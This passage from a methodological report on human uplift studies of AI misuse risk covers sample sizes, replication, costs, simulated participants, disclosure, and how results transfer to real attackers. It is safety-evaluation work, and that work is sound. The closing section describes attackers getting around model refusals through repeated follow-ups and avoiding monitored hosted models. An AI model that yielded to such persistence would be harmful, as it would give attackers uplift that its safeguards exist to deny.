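More people also cost more to recruit and train. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on experimental design, expresses the cost of recruiting someone as a number of tasks and looks for the cheapest design that is precise enough. With the formula above, the best number of tasks per person is (s_r/s_p) × √c, where c is that cost. If recruiting someone costs as much as nine tasks, the best number is five. Twenty people per group doing five tasks each would then cost slightly less than ten people per group doing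 20 each, and the standard error would be 5.9 points instead of 7.2.

The formula requires several assumptions:

- The researchers assign people at random, and participants don't influence one another.
- People's stable levels vary equally in both groups, and so does the noise.
- The noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in another.
- The AI effect does not vary by task.

### Why 200 answers are not 200 people

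If ten people each do 20 tasks, they produce 200 answers. An analyst who treated these answers as independent would calculate a standard error of √(2 × (225 + 625)/200) = 2.9 points instead of 7.2. If the model made no difference, the analyst would still find a significant effect about 42% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

The error occurs because answers from the same person are alike. If a strong participant is assigned to the model group by chance, all 20 of their answers score higher, and the analyst counts this one piece of luck 20 times. In this example, stable differences between people make up 26% of the variance in scores on a given task, a share known as the intraclass correlation. The 200 answers therefore contain about as much information about the group's average as 33 answers from 33 different people. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting this correlation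 in studies with grouped data, so that others can check the calculation and plan their own studies.

The analyst can avoid the mistake by averaging each person's answers and then comparing the groups using the ten averages from each, or by using a statistical model with a term for each person.

### Tasks are a sample too

AI usually helps more on some tasks than on others, which breaks the last assumption in the list. This doesn't matter if the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks. But most reports draw conclusions about a whole field, such as "biology questions", and a different set of questions might have given a different uplift.

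Suppose that the AI effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. With ten people per group and 20 tasks, the standard error for the whole field rises from 7.2 to 8.4 points. Even with unlimited people it would be 20/√20 = 4.5 points, and only more tasks could reduce it. With enough people, even a small accidental advantage in the choice of tasks will be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the variation across tasks. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) cites work showing that the rate of false positives can approach 100% as researchers add participants.

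In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,621 people. In the original study, people who saw an AI's advice did better on three tasks than either people alone or the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage held up for judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, with 50 questions each, but not for logical reasoning, which had 20. The estimated advantage for logical reasoning was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

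### Should each person work both ways?

In the examples so far, each person works either with AI or without it. If everyone does both, as METR's developers did, stable differences between people cancel out.

If the same 20 people each did ten of the 20 tasks with AI and ten without, the standard error would fall from 7.2 to 2.5 points, assuming that everyone gains equally from AI and the analysis allows for differences in task difficulty. If people's true uplifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 3.4 points. A study with separate groups would need about 90 people instead of 20 to reach 3.4.

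When everyone works under both conditions, extra tasks can help more than extra people, since most of the remaining error may be noise in individual answers. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) found this pattern in simulations of such experiments. In one case, power stayed below 60% with 20 items, even with 96 participants.

The drawback is carry-over, in which people get tired or use what they learned from the AI in later tasks without it. Randomising the order spreads tiredness equally across both conditions, but it doesn't remove the effect of learning from the AI, which raises unaided scores only for people who use AI first. If it raises their unaided scores by 6 points, and half of the participants start with AI, the study will understate uplift by 3 points.

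A bias of 3 points may be acceptable in a small study, where chance could easily cause a larger error. But recruiting more people doesn't reduce the bias, so in this example separate groups become more accurate at about 45 people per group. Separate groups are also safer when the task can't be repeated, or when participants are likely to learn a lot, as in a laboratory project that lasts for weeks.

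In the main data that Riedl and Weidmann used, everyone worked alone before working with AI, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Some participants, chosen at random, worked alone for a second round before they got the AI. These participants' results suggested slight tiredness rather than learning, so the main analysis probably slightly understates the benefit of AI.

### Why rare success requires more people

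When the outcome is pass or fail, the necessary sample depends heavily on how many people pass without AI. This table shows roughly how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the success rate:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Expected successes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 8 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 16 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 22 |
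| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | 23 |

As in the laboratory trial with novices, people who would fail either way provide little information, so the study has to continue until enough people succeed.

When few participants succeed, a doubling of the success rate is harder to detect, but a rise of a fixed number of percentage points is easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 432 people per group, while a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether relative or absolute change matters before choosing a sample size.

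If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, researchers can't calculate a risk ratio. Even if none of 50 people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that shows how weak the evidence from a few successes can be. On the first attempt, three of five people with a model completed the task, compared with one of five without. If the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time.

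The researchers concluded that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for significance tests to make sense in such studies, and recommended recording each step in detail. These records are a useful addition to a larger sample because they can show how a model helped someone. They can't replace a larger sample, because they can't show whether the more capable people happened to be in the model group.

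### Is working with AI a separate ability?

People differ in how well they work alone and in how much they gain from AI. How closely the two are related matters because, if they were the same ability, an evaluator could use a test without AI to predict who would do best with AI.

Riedl and Weidmann studied this with existing data from *ChatBench*, an experiment in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate an average uplift of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

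They used an item-response model, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Because different people answered the same questions, the model can distinguish an able person from one who got easy questions. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and gave each question a separate difficulty for each condition. This version predicted held-out answers much better than a version with a single ability per person.

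The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the ranking changed considerably.

Riedl and Weidmann also write that solo ability leaves 88.4% of the variance in joint performance to "distinct collaborative skill". This figure is simply 1 − 0.34² = 0.8844. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain, and the 88.4% is what remains. It restates the correlation and adds no further evidence. It is also less precise than it looks, as one can see by converting the ends of the interval in the same way:

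| Data | Correlation (95% interval) | Share that solo ability does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.54) | 88% (71% to 98%) |
| Participants with six solo questions | 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79) | 59% (38% to 77%) |

The second row covers people who answered twice as many questions alone, which makes their solo ability easier to estimate. Two abilities still fit their data better than one, but the two are much more closely related. The evidence that the abilities differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

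The percentage also refers to variance in estimated ability, not in actual scores, which depend on the questions and chance as well. The variance that solo ability doesn't predict may reflect things other than collaborative skill, such as effort, tiredness or willingness to accept the AI's answer. In the basic version of the model, it may also reflect which of the two AI models a person received. The correlation doesn't measure how much AI helps on average. It could be high or low even if everyone gained 30 points.

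### What an average can hide

Suppose that scores without AI follow a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 40 points and a standard deviation of 15, and that 80 points is enough to complete a dangerous project. In one population, AI adds 4 points for everyone. In another, it adds 40 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest.

| | Average uplift | People who reach 80 points |
|---|---|---|
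| No AI | – | 4 in 1,000 |
| Everyone gains 4 points | 4 points | 8 in 1,000 |
| One in ten gains 40 points | 4 points | 53 in 1,000 |

Averages alone would not distinguish the last two cases, although more than six times as many people reach the threshold in one as in the other. The share of people who reach the threshold is more relevant to a question about misuse than the average is.

A verified success shows that someone like that participant can complete the task at least once, but the top score in a small sample is a poor estimate of what the most capable users can do. If one person in 100 gains a great deal from AI, a group of ten will include no such person 90% of the time, and a group of 75 will include none almost half the time. A study needs about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

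The top score also rises with the size of the group. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten people typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If one group is larger, its top performer will probably score higher even if AI has no effect.

The highest score in a group usually reflects some good luck. In the earlier example, 20 people did ten tasks with AI and ten without. If every one of them had a true uplift of exactly 10 points, noise alone would give their measured uplifts a standard deviation of about 11 points. The top participant would typically appear to gain about 31 points, and a report might wrongly credit that person with a special talent for using AI.

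### How to measure differences in uplift

Researchers can estimate how much uplift really varies between people by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured uplifts. In the example, noise contributes a variance of 2 × 625/10 = 125. If the measured uplifts have a variance of 225, the true uplifts have a variance of about 100, or a standard deviation of about 10 points. With only 20 people, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points.

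The same numbers help to interpret an individual result. Real differences between people account for 100/225, or 44%, of the variance in measured uplifts. If the average uplift is 10 points and someone appears to gain 40, the best estimate of that person's true uplift is 10 + 0.44 × 30 = 23 points. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it combines the person's own results with those of the group. Raising the share to 80% would require each person to do about 50 tasks with AI and 50 without.

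Riedl and Weidmann use partial pooling, and they make no claims about individuals. With three solo questions per person, the typical uncertainty about someone's solo ability was slightly larger than the estimated spread between people. They report that none of the 667 participants had a clearly negative expected uplift. This is weak evidence that AI harms nobody's results, because partial pooling pulls everyone's estimate towards a positive average when there are so few answers per person.

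Noise can also make weak participants appear to gain the most. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly alone and a 70% chance with AI. On three solo questions, one person in eight will get none right and one in eight will get all three. On average, the first group will appear to gain 70 points from AI and the second to lose 30, although everyone's true uplift is 20 points. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of solo questions to sort people by ability and another to calculate their uplift.

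With separate groups, nobody has a score in both conditions, so the data provide only limited evidence about how uplift differs between people. Uplift must differ if scores vary more with AI than without, but it may also differ if they vary equally. For example, if AI raises one person's score from 40 to 60 and lowers another's from 60 to 40, the scores in both conditions are 40 and 60.

A separate-group trial can still test whether uplift differs between two kinds of people, such as those with and without programming experience. *Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for about four times as many participants as for the average effect. Each uplift estimate uses only half of the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. If the difference in uplift is half as large as the average uplift, the study needs 16 times as many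 participants as for the average effect.

The choice of tasks also matters, because people's skill hardly affects the result when they can copy the model's answer. Peh and colleagues calculate that when copying succeeds half the time, a test needs three times as many tasks to measure skill as precisely as a test where copying never succeeds, at least for people whose ability matches the difficulty of the tasks.

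A person's uplift may also depend on how often the AI is right. Riedl and Weidmann analyzed data from Bansal and colleagues and found that people differed considerably in how readily they followed the AI's advice. Those who followed it most did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Someone who gains a lot from an accurate model might therefore lose the most with a less accurate one.

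Testing the top performers again on new tasks is the most direct way to find out whether they are talented or lucky. If their lead was mostly luck, it will largely disappear. If there is no time for a second session, researchers can pick the top performers using half of the tasks and calculate their uplift from the other half.

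## Can such a study be repeated, and what does it cost?

Researchers can check a result by reanalysing the same data, repeating the study with new people, or repeating it with a new model. Each check addresses a different question and has different obstacles.

| Check | Question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyse the same data | Do the data support the reported result? | The researchers may not share their data, code or chat logs |
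| Repeat with new people | Would other participants get the same result from the same model? | The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model |
| Repeat with a new model | Has the uplift changed? | People and the internet have changed too |

Reanalysis is the cheapest check. Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the laboratory trial's notebooks and, without recruiting new participants, changed the explanation for more than half of the failures in the cloning task.

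*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites large projects that rechecked findings in the social and behavioural sciences. When other researchers independently analysed the same data, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same overall conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. With new data, about half of the findings held up, and the effects were typically less than half as large as in the original study. A repeat study may therefore need a much larger sample than the original to detect the effect.

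### When the model changes

Most trials use models hosted on the developer's servers, so the developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters at any time, often without telling anyone. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had kept its name but started refusing more requests, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because the drug stays the same throughout.

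The laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to Hong and colleagues, the model group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 study days and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Participants could therefore use GPT-5 in at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most five.

Everyone in the model group received the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet-only group remained fair. But the result measures the effect of access to a changing set of models, not of any one model. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because the tasks opened at different times. Someone who grew cells in July and produced a virus in August may have used different models for each.

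A change distorts the results more when it reaches only some participants. Suppose an update raises a model's uplift from 10 points to 20. If everyone does half the work before the update and half after it, the study finds an uplift of 15 points, which is correct for the period as a whole but describes neither version. But if the researchers test novices before the update and experts after it, the experts will appear to gain twice as much, even if both groups would have gained the same from either version. Researchers can avoid this by testing both groups every week of the study and recording the model version for each conversation.

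Hosted models can also fail. During the Oxford medical trial, GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes did not respond in time, and Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants. They also changed their plan from exactly 300 people per group to 600 answers per group, so group sizes ranged from 301 to 343.

The practitioners mainly recommend that developers guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of a study and keep a copy that researchers can use later, under secure conditions if necessary. Models with public weights are easier to preserve. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run the version of Llama 3 from the Oxford trial, but repeating the trial with GPT-4o depends on OpenAI continuing to provide the same version.

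### When the people change

Even a perfectly preserved model might give a different result a year later, because new participants will have had more practice with AI. One practitioner pointed out that even the same people would perform differently after six months. Two studies a year apart therefore differ in more than the model, as in this invented example:

| Year of study | Model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
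| 2025 | Old | 10 points |
| 2026 | Old | 16 points |
| 2026 | New | 25 points |

Uplift rose from 10 points to 25, but testing the old model again in the 2026 study shows that the new model adds 9 of those 15 points for the same kind of user. The other 6 come from changes in people, in the internet or in how the researchers ran the study. If the 2026 study had tested only the new model, readers might have credited it with the whole rise.

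This design needs an extra group of participants and an old model that still works. It can also make the old model look worse than it once did, because people used to newer models may write questions that are too vague for it. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 tested both models at the same time, so growing experience with AI cannot explain the difference between them.

### What practitioners report

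Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, approached 53 people with experience of human uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. Nine of the 16 studies were public, four were under review, and the practitioners did not expect to publish the other three, for security or commercial reasons. The team tried to recruit more people from AI companies but interviewed only one, so the true share of unpublished studies is probably higher.

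The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If half of 110 participants have access to a model, a study of a pass-or-fail task has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to about 44%. A typical study could therefore easily miss a doubling to 40%, and a repeat of the same size could easily fail to detect a real effect.

The practitioners also described a conflict between speed and rigour. A rigorous study can take months or years, and by then both the model and the question may have changed. Journal reviewers sometimes ask why the researchers did not try another model, as if they could rerun the study as easily as a benchmark.

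Some proposed remedies would require organisations to work together. Shared libraries of tasks would save each team from designing its own and make results easier to compare, although a public task may end up in a model's training data. Companies could also make better use of staged releases. If a company can't give a new tool to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare those users with the ones still waiting. This costs little and involves real users, but it works only for ordinary uses of AI and can't be used to study attacks.

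### What a trial costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. In a note for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, compares this with two biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. The trial was therefore not unusually expensive to set up.

Unlike a study with human participants, a benchmark can test dozens of later models for little more than the price of computing. Righetti argues that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were still worse than experts, and that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. That makes the lower cost of benchmarks less of an advantage for ruling out danger. A benchmark can still rank models that have passed the experts, as long as none gets close to a perfect score.

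Some of a trial's costs are fixed, such as designing and piloting the tasks and obtaining ethics approval. Others grow with the number of participants, such as pay and laboratory materials. Righetti writes that most costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Adding one is straightforward if participants can choose between models, as they could in the laboratory trial, but researchers need a separate group of people who use the added model to find out what it contributes.

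He does not give a breakdown. Suppose that $1.2 million was fixed and the other $0.7 million was for participants, or about $4,600 each:

| Study | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The original trial | 153 | $1.9 million |
| The same trial again, with the preparation already done | 153 | $0.7 million |
| The original trial with a third group for another model | 230 | $2.3 million |
| A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate | 640 | $4.1 million |

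The last row assumes that 6.6% of people complete the core tasks without a model, as in the original study, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims. Using that threshold would require about 70% more people.

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is not money but a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operations. That is plausible for a repeat of the same size, but money is also a serious obstacle to a larger trial that could settle whether models double the rate of a rare success.

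### Trials alongside release testing

Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing to release it. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, not including preparation, and its results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By Righetti's count, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

He therefore proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year at first. Companies would still benchmark every model before release, and each trial would show what the scores mean for real users. If scores rose sharply between two trials but uplift did not, evaluators would have reason to worry less about the next rise in scores. When decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear.

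The proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but this does not work for models with public weights. Righetti acknowledges that the approach also fails if a few months of higher risk would be intolerable, or if the next trial is too far off. Since safeguards take months to develop, he wants companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed.

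Two trials a year would also provide few data points for relating benchmark scores to uplift, and each would be uncertain. The laboratory trial's confidence interval for the core tasks was about 17 percentage points wide. With intervals that wide, distinguishing a real change in uplift from chance could take years, unless the trials were much larger or measured progress in finer steps.

### Can simulated users replace people?

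Replacing participants with language models would remove most of the cost and delay. Bean and colleagues tested this substitution by rerunning the Oxford trial with simulated patients. They gave one model the scenario and the two questions and told it to get help from one of the three models in the trial. The two models exchanged messages until the simulated patient answered the questions. The researchers ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations.

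| | Real participants with a model | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the best action | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone. Adding a simulated patient lowered that rate by a little over half as much as adding a real person did, so someone who relied on the simulation would have noticed the loss but badly underestimated it.

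Simulated patients also varied far less than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right action either every time or never. Real participants given the same scenario and model often disagreed.

A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hard for people, but there was little sign of that. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing an action on one scenario than on another, people tended to score about 3 points higher. The relationship was similar or weaker for the other two models. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The simulated patients' inflated scores are stronger evidence against using them.

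Other studies from 2026 found similar problems with different tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Both played customers asking an AI agent for help with flights or online orders. The simulated customers were too polite and too alike, gave all their details at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier for the agent and inflated its success rate.

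Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. Better models were not reliably better at imitating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series, so evaluators can't assume that this gap will close as models improve.

One of the six measures gave more encouraging results. It compares the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at five levels of task difficulty. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average. The difference between batches of people was about 8 points. Some simulators may therefore be nearly as good as a new batch of people for roughly estimating how often an agent will succeed, at least on well-defined customer-service tasks. But uplift in a misuse study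 may be only a few points, so even a small bias in one direction matters.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether simulators rely on AI answers as often as people do. In the original experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Even the best simulator's reliance rates were off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used fairly small and old open models, so newer ones might do better.

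One of these models, Qwen 72B, ranked the experiment's 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But people relied far more on confident answers than on hesitant ones, so a rule based only on how confidently the answers were worded would have matched people's ranking even more closely.

Simulations can also find effects that don't exist in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, simulated participants produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples. One likely reason is that simulated people vary too little, which makes small differences look certain. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found large differences between GPT-4o and real participants, partly because people often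 settle for a result that is good enough. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users unreliable proxies in its subtitle.

Wang and Hu also cite some evidence in favor of simulated participants. In work by Park and colleagues, models given interviews with real people reproduced some of their survey answers and some experimental results. But reproducing someone's opinions is different from reproducing their mistakes in an unfamiliar task. An uplift study would also need a simulated comparison group, and a model playing a novice without AI already knows much of what the novice is supposed to lack. Simulated participants also can't show whether real ones would make physical mistakes, such as spilling a sample.

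Simulated users are more useful for piloting a study than for replacing its participants. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents in pilots, where they can reveal unclear instructions or an unintended shortcut before the researchers start paying people. The evidence so far supports using real participants to produce the study's results.

### What should authors disclose?

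Anyone who wants to repeat a study first has to know what the researchers did. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things a report should contain, including the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the results that would have changed the conclusion. They wrote the list for chemical and biological benchmarks and warn that it is not sufficient for human uplift studies.

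An appendix gives provisional advice for such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Authors should explain how they chose the task, what they mean by terms such as "novice", how they recruited participants and how much experience with AI the participants had. They should also describe any training, the tools each group could use and the steps they took against cheating, and say which effects the study was too small to detect.

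*Principles and Guidelines* is written for trials with people and goes further. Its 33 guidelines ask researchers to register their plan in advance, report every departure from it, and publish their code and anonymised data for each participant. They should also declare any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models. The guidelines distinguish four levels of openness:

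| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The authors say which of these practices they followed |
| Sharing | They make the data, code and materials available |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that the materials are complete and the code produces the reported results |
| Repeatability | Others reanalyse the data or repeat the study |

Readers are meant to put more trust in a study that reaches a higher level. The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies.

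Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before it began and their statistical analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the assignment. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two funders each had a representative on that board, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Readers can take this into account only because Hong and colleagues disclosed it, though it doesn't show that the funders influenced the results.

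Full openness can conflict with security. The trial's chat logs contain advice on producing a virus, given by models without their usual safety filters. The virus was harmless, but some of the advice could apply to other viruses. Companies may also want to keep their methods or unreleased models secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which would confirm in the report that it had received them. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar system in which different readers see different amounts of detail.

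With such arrangements, outsiders know that someone has checked the work but can't repeat the analysis themselves. The arrangements also depend on the company's cooperation. Researchers can secure the right to publish in a contract before the study starts, though a small team that needs a company's model may not be able to insist on this.

Many of the details that reports omit are not dangerous. One practitioner complained that companies' reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Publishing the time limit, the number of participants and the comparison group's tools would hardly help an attacker, and without these details nobody can interpret the result, let alone repeat the study.

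## Do the results hold for other users and for people who intend harm?

A repeat study can confirm a result for people like the original participants. Evaluators often want to apply it to different people, such as the millions who will use a model after its release or the few who may try to cause harm with it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem transportability and ask what justifies applying an effect found in one population to another. They observe that researchers tend to list threats to such a transfer, which looks prudent, but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it, because stating them invites criticism.

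### When does an effect carry over?

Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researcher can take the effect for each age group from the trial and the size of each group from New York:

Effect in the new population = sum of (effect in each group × that group's share of the new population)

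The same formula works for uplift. In the earlier invented example, the model adds 5 points for inexperienced users and 30 for skilled ones:

| | Inexperienced | Skilled | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study sample | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points |
| New population | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 points |

An evaluator who knows only the average of 10 can't make this calculation. It requires an uplift estimate for each group, the size of each group in the new population, and a good reason to believe that the two populations don't differ in any other effect modifier.

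The evaluator also has to measure the characteristic that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a trial that records people's language skills because nobody measured their age. An uplift study might similarly record how long people have used chatbots instead of how well they use them. Suppose 80% of long-time users in the study are skilled, but only 40% of those in the new population are. Long-time users then gain 25 points on average in the study and 15 in the new population, so applying the study's average would overestimate their uplift by 10 points. This mistake is easy to make because many studies rely on people's own accounts of their experience with AI.

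### What if the study left a group out?

Suppose half of the new population are skilled AI users and half are trained laboratory technicians, and the study included no technicians. The skilled users, whose uplift is 30 points, contribute 0.5 × 30 = 15 points to the average. If the model adds nothing for technicians, the average uplift is 15 points, and if it adds 40 points for them, the average is 35. The study's data can't show which case is true, and recruiting more novices wouldn't change that.

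Other information can narrow the range of possible uplift. If technicians average 70 out of 100 without the model, their average uplift can't exceed 30 points. That still leaves a wide range, and the model could also lower their scores.

Epidemiologists face this problem when a drug trial excludes patients who will later take the drug. Such a trial violates positivity, the condition that every relevant kind of person in the new population also appears in the study. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses. Researchers can limit their claim to the groups they studied, which leaves the original question unanswered, or they can stop adjusting for the characteristic that sets the missing group apart, which assumes that it makes no difference. The paper instead proposes combining a statistical model with a simulation. The simulation needs outside knowledge about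 the missing group, and such knowledge is scarce for people who plan attacks.

### Who stands in for attackers?

Evaluators cannot recruit real attackers and randomly give half of them a model, so they use proxy participants, usually students, professionals or experts in the field. Seven of the 16 studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues concerned worst-case misuse. The practitioners warned that proxy participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers. Some of these differences probably make the measured uplift too high, others make it too low, and for several the direction is unknown.

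| Difference | How attackers may differ from participants | Likely error in the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | They care about the goal and may persist after failures | Unknown |
| Time | They may have months or years | Too low if hardly anyone finishes in the time allowed, otherwise unknown |
| Teamwork | They may combine several people's skills | Unknown |
| Money | They have to find their own equipment and materials, or can afford to hire experts | Probably too high |
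| Prior skill | They may know much more or much less | Unknown |
| Choice of route | They can choose the method that suits them best | Too low if the tested route is one where the model helps little |
| Fear of detection | They may avoid models that a company monitors | Probably too high for hosted models, possibly too low for downloadable ones |

In a cybersecurity trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a series. They think it gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A determined attacker would have continued anyway, so they would not get the motivational part of the benefit. But determined people might also put more effort into learning to use the model well, which would increase the uplift.

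Participants in that trial had eight hours, and almost nobody finished the harder tasks with or without AI. When both groups fail, the measured uplift is close to zero even if the model brought people much closer to succeeding. Someone with months to work might build on that progress and succeed. On tasks that many participants finish, extra time could widen the gap between the groups or let people without a model catch up.

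Teams can make up for an individual's weaknesses, including poor prompting. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a safety report published with the model) describes an exercise that paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the other three. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise did not measure uplift. A model may add less to an attacking team that already has a specialist.

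Money matters because studies usually supply things that an attacker would have to obtain. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked in an equipped laboratory, and good advice is of little use to someone without one. A wealthy group, on the other hand, could hire the expertise that a novice gets from a chatbot. In both cases the model would add less than it did in the study, although a wealthy group could also pay for more computing.

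The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps novices or skilled people more. On the easiest series of tasks in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite result from a comparison by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The comparison covered 1,078 teams in a three-day hacking competition, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams with agents were much more productive than those without, but less skilled teams did worse with agents. Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

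Skill with AI can also partly replace skill in the field. In another hacking contest, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people with little hacking experience but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking experience and little AI expertise solved few problems. Recording only participants' hacking experience would therefore not be enough to predict how much an attacker gains from AI.

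Attackers can also choose their route, whereas most studies assign one. In this invented example, a model helps far more with one route than with the other:

| Route | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| B | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Whichever is better | 10% (A) | 20% (B) | 10 points |

A study of route A would find an uplift of 2 points, but an attacker who knows which route is best would gain 10. A study of route B would find 18 points, which is too high because people without the model would have chosen route A. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the routes to study anything, but that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

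Fear of detection affects how attackers work both with and without AI. Researchers often remove a model's safeguards for a trial, while an attacker would have to get around them and risk being noticed by the company that provides the model. Even in the cybersecurity trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But fear of detection also stops attackers from asking a colleague or posting a question online. A model that runs on their own computer lets them get help privately, so it may be more useful to them than to a participant with nothing to hide.

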